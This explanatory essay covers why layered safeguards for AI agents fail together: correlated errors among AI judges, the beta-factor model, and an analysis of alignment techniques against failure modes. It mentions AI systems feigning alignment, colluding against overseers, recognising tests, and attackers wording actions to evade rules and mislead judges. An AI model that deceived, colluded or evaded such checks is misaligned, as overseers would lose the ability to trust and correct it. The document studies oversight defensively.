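Practice also raises agreement. Li and colleagues' kappa was only about 0.3 to 0.4 at first, largely because of ambiguous borderline cases, and rose after calibration. High agreement may therefore show that a team has learned to apply its definitions consistently, and a newcomer with only the written definitions might do worse.

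Some disagreement may not be error. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that experts disagreed about which step had caused a failure in up to about 60 per cent of cases. In one example, an analyst who expected the agents to start with a web search blamed a different step from an analyst who thought they could start with code. The paper concludes that more than one attribution can be valid, and that benchmarks with a single official answer underestimate how well language models diagnose failures.

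That may explain some of the models' poor results, but probably not all. In *Diagnosing with Insights*, Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026) inserted faults into successful runs, so the cause of each failure was known. GPT-5.1, the best model they tested without their diagnostic system, attributed only 18 per cent of failures correctly.

### What agreement leaves open

High agreement doesn't show that a taxonomy covers most failures. Li and colleagues took 50 random failures from their GitHub records and judged that MAST had no suitable mode for 39 of them. This is partly because MAST concerns teams of agents, while many of the GitHub failures involved outside tools or infrastructure. The judgements are also uncertain. A separate method, which compared the two taxonomies type by type, gave 33 instead of 39 and matched the case-by-case verdicts on 36 of the 50 failures, a kappa (agreement corrected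 for chance) of only about 0.32.

Agreement on a label also does not show that the label identifies the cause of a failure. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to agents that investigate faults in computer systems. With Gemini 3 Flash, "incorrect verification" appeared in 66 per cent of failed runs but also in 14 per cent of successful ones. With GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 94 and 50 per cent. The label helps to predict failure, but an agent can evidently verify something incorrectly and still succeed.

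Annotators can also agree because they share a mistake. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026), which concerns AI in education, warns that raters may label pupils' engagement very consistently while systematically missing quiet pupils. Similarly, two auditors who were both used to the hospital's loose standard for suppliers would agree that nothing was wrong.

Whether an act counts as a failure can depend on the setting. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents that serve different people and keep private information, and finds that an act may be loyal to one person and a failure for another. MAST counts withholding information from another agent as a failure, but a purchasing agent that conceals its maximum price from a supplier's agent is doing its job.

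### Testing a diagnosis by repair

A stronger test is to apply the repair that the diagnosis implies and see whether it works. But language models are partly random, so a second attempt may go differently by chance. When Luan and colleagues reran their 536 failed tasks without changing anything, the same failure recurred only 68 per cent of the time. A developer who changed something before rerunning might credit the change with an improvement that was due to luck.

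They therefore recorded every response from the models and tools. To test a diagnosis, they replayed the recording up to the suspect step, gave the agent a correction there, and let it continue live. For example, if an agent had been repeating the same actions, the correction listed what it had already tried and asked for an action that would make progress. One such correction repaired 20 per cent of the failures. Rerunning the whole task up to three times, with or without general criticism of the failed answer, repaired at most 7 per cent.

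The targeted repairs still failed in four cases out of five, so an unsuccessful repair doesn't show that the diagnosis was wrong. The agent may have ignored the correction or made another mistake later. The method is also better suited to failures that happen at an identifiable step. To test for drift, the hospital would have to replay months of small exceptions, and to test for capture, it would have to change who pays the auditor and wait for the next reports.

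## Do different safeguards fail together?

Even a well-targeted repair often fails, and no safeguard works every time. Designers therefore combine several so that one can catch what another misses, an approach engineers call defence in depth. Poulat (2013), in *Successive evolutions of the Defence in depth concept*, describes the nuclear safety version as consecutive, independent levels of protection that would all have to fail before anyone came to harm. Dung and Mai note that Google DeepMind and OpenAI both appeal to this idea. Defence in depth works only if the safeguards fail for different reasons.

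### The arithmetic of a shared cause

Suppose three safeguards check the purchasing agent's orders: a fixed rule that blocks uncertified products, an AI reviewer, and the manager. Each misses one bad order in ten. If their misses are independent, all three miss one bad order in a thousand (0.1³).

Now suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's misses have a cause that defeats all three, such as a forged safety certificate. That cause alone lets through one bad order in a hundred (0.1 × 0.1), so joint failure is about ten times as likely as before. When several safeguards fail at once for one shared reason, reliability engineers call it a common-cause failure.

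The usual way to calculate it is the beta-factor model, which Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, trace to K. N. Fleming in 1975. It splits a component's failure rate λ into an independent part and a shared part:

λ = (1 − β)λ + βλ.

Here β is the fraction of the component's failures that have a common cause. For n safeguards that each miss a share p of bad orders, the chance that all of them miss the same one is approximately

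βp + [(1 − β)p]ⁿ.

With p = 0.1 and β = 0.1, more safeguards soon stop helping:

| Number of safeguards | All fail, if independent | All fail, if β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.01% |

Adding more safeguards never brings the figure below βp, which is 1 per cent. To get lower, the hospital has to change what the safeguards share. Rausand and Lundteigen divide a common cause into a root cause and a coupling factor, which is the property that exposes several components to the root cause. Here the root cause is the forgery, and the coupling factor is the safeguards' reliance on the same certificate. The hospital could remove the root cause by checking certificates with the issuer, or it could test a box of gloves, which gives it one safeguard that doesn't depend on the certificate.

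Engineers often use a checklist to estimate β for industrial equipment. The checklist in the safety standard IEC 61508 gives values between 1 and 10 per cent for sensors, though critics find its scores somewhat arbitrary. The model is also crude, because it assumes that a common cause disables every component. It doesn't account for a cause that defeats the AI reviewer and the manager but not the fixed rule.

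### Seven techniques and seven failure modes

Dung and Mai looked for shared causes among alignment techniques. They published a preprint in October 2025 and a conference version in 2026. They consider seven conditions under which a technique might fail:

- Cost: developers are unwilling or unable to accept what safety costs them, for example in lost performance.
- Capability growth: AI abilities become extreme or advance in sudden jumps.
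- Deception: systems start pretending to be aligned early in their development.
- Collusion: AI systems that should check one another cooperate against their overseers.
- Emergent misalignment: training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave widely.
- Hard evaluation: judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- Generalisation: a system carries its alignment training into new situations in a dangerous way.

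Their results, according to their summary table, are as follows:

| Technique | How it should work | Vulnerable to |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | People rate a model's outputs, and training favours what they rate highly | All except cost and collusion |
| Reinforcement learning from AI feedback | An AI evaluator does the rating, guided by written principles | All except cost |
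| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, which learns to outperform it | All except cost |
| Debate | Two AI systems argue opposite sides, and training rewards the one that convinces a human judge | All except deception; cost unclear |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find internal patterns that go with concepts such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken them | Deception, generalisation |
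| Scientist AI | A new type of system explains observations and answers questions but pursues no goals | Cost; capability growth and collusion unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among weaker AI systems, a stronger one learns from the combined result, and the process repeats | Cost, generalisation |

The first three techniques share five weaknesses. All three adjust a model that gained most of its abilities in earlier training, so they inherit whatever went wrong there. They also depend on somebody's ability to judge or label outputs. If a model can produce work that its evaluators can't assess, switching from human to AI ratings may not help. A developer who used all three would therefore have fewer than three independent layers of protection.

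Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better. Debate gives each system an incentive to expose the other's lies, which could reveal a deceptive model. Representation engineering is applied after a model has developed its abilities, so an already deceptive model might fool it. But because it works on the model's internals, it doesn't depend, as debate does, on a person who can follow a difficult argument or a second AI system that refuses to collude. It might also suppress the internal "personas" that researchers have linked to emergent misalignment.

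According to the table, the two techniques still share one weakness, generalisation. Dung and Mai overlook this in their discussion, where they describe representation engineering as prone only to deception. In their more detailed analysis, they warn that training a model against its internal signs of deception may teach it to deceive more effectively. The two techniques together therefore leave a serious gap, and nobody has yet shown that debate works in a leading general-purpose model.

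The table and the text differ on other entries too, in both the preprint and the conference version. The table marks iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, but the text describes it as prone to both. The text also describes capability growth as a failure mode of Scientist AI, which the table marks as "unclear". Dung and Mai recommend Scientist AI and iterated amplification as the techniques with the fewest failure modes, but if the text is right, iterated amplification has four, twice as many as representation engineering.

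Dung and Mai emphasise that their analysis is theoretical. It identifies coupling factors but can't provide a value for β, because two techniques that share a weakness might still fail on different occasions. It also leaves out monitoring and safety tests, which are easier to study by experiment.

### AI judges that make the same mistakes

Software engineers have long known that people working separately can still make the same mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts how John Knight and Nancy Leveson compared programs that people had written independently from one specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the hard parts of a problem. A recent replication with 48 programs written by AI coding agents also found substantial overlap in their failures.

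Language models show the same pattern when they answer questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. This is a problem for an AI judge that relies on its own knowledge, because it will accept a wrong answer that it would also have given.

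Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how much a panel of judges is worth. Nine models from seven developers decided whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli counted a verdict as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, the panel is worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

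independent votes. With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, that is 9/4.13, or about 2.2. Even an endless supply of similar judges would be worth only 1/φ, or about 2.6. (Identical copies of one model, with φ = 1, would be worth a single vote.)

When this panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9.1 per cent of the time. For independent judges of the same accuracy, the figure would have been about 0.02 per cent. Using models from different developers barely helped, and the most strongly correlated pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

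Some of these errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences. But the panel was worth only 2.7 votes even on items where at least 80 per cent of people agreed. Using a different type of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models also made nearly all the confident errors of a specialised decision model.

Better models may make the problem worse. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend across 130 models. If three judges each halve their miss rate for bad orders from 10 to 5 per cent, but β rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the chance that all three miss the same bad order increases from about 2.1 to 2.5 per cent.

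Goel and colleagues also found that judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. In weak-to-strong training, one of Dung and Mai's seven techniques, the stronger model gained more when its mistakes differed from its supervisor's.

### A fixed rule and an AI judge

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) is the most direct test of combined safeguards. It used 560 actions that an AI agent should never take, such as deleting a production database. One safeguard was a set of 174 rules that searched the text of each action for forbidden patterns. The others were AI judges that read the same text and decided whether to block the action.

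| Pair of safeguards | Missed by each alone | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and an AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The second judge caught only about half of what the first had missed, while the rules caught nearly nine-tenths. In the beta-factor model, the two judges' result corresponds to a β of about 0.46, far above the range that engineers expect for industrial sensors. Both judges in this pair were Claude models, but Yang found no clear advantage in using judges from different developers.

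A safeguard's own accuracy was a poor guide to what it added to a combined system. Yang extended the rules to cover more cloud-computing commands, which cut their miss rate from 13.9 to 11.1 per cent on a stricter count. But the extension caught nothing that a panel of three judges had missed, so the combined system was no safer.

It is unclear why the judges err together. They may share a flaw, or some cases may be hard for any language model. Yang estimates that difficulty accounts for 32 to 62 per cent of the excess joint failures, depending on how difficulty is measured.

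Rules are not a general solution, as the original rules missed 53 per cent of a separate set of actions they weren't designed for. A safeguard with that miss rate lets through about half of what its partner misses, even if the two fail independently. Yang detected no correlation between the rules' misses and the judges', but had too few joint misses to establish that they were independent.

The results also depend on what happens when a judge refers an action to a person. One judge did this for 47 of the 560 actions. Its miss rate was 1.4 per cent if referrals counted as successes and 9.8 per cent if they didn't. The lower figure is justified only if somebody reviews the referrals. If a manager approves 200 requests a day without reading them, the higher figure is more realistic.

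Safeguards that fail independently by accident may still fail together when an adversary targets both, and nobody in the experiment was trying to get past them. Even an attacker who submitted harmful actions at random would have about an even chance of getting one past both the rules and the judge within 55 attempts. An attacker who learned the rules could do better by wording an action to avoid them and adding text that misleads the judge.

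### Which safeguards to combine

Sorting failures by route helps here because it reveals shared causes that a list of safeguards would hide. The hospital could take each class and ask which of its safeguards the same cause would defeat:

| Shared cause | Safeguards it could defeat together | Safeguard more likely to survive |
|---|---|---|
| Optimisation: a supplier words its product page to please language models | The agent's own judgement and every AI reviewer that reads the page | A test of the delivered gloves |
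| Drift: everyone has got used to exceptions | The manager, and an AI reviewer trained on the manager's approvals | A newcomer who compares recent orders with January's rule |
| Capture: the developer pays the auditor and selects the logs | The audit, and any reviewer that uses those logs | The hospital's own delivery records |
| Self-reference: the agent recognises tests | Every test before deployment | Random audits of real orders |
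| Many agents: one supplier controls hundreds of accounts | Public ratings and members' votes | References from buyers the hospital already knows |

Two safeguards in the same class don't necessarily fail together. Monthly savings and supplier ratings are both proxies that somebody could exploit, but false reviews would raise a supplier's rating without making its gloves cheaper. The table therefore suggests which combinations to try, but the hospital still has to measure whether they fail together.

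It could do so by planting harmless test orders that every safeguard ought to reject and recording which safeguards miss each one. Suppose there are 1,000 such orders and three safeguards that each miss a tenth of them. About one order would get past all three if the safeguards failed independently, and about eleven would if β were 0.1. The orders that all three missed would also help in choosing which safeguard to add. If most of them came with a product page written to please language models, a glove test would help more than another AI reviewer.
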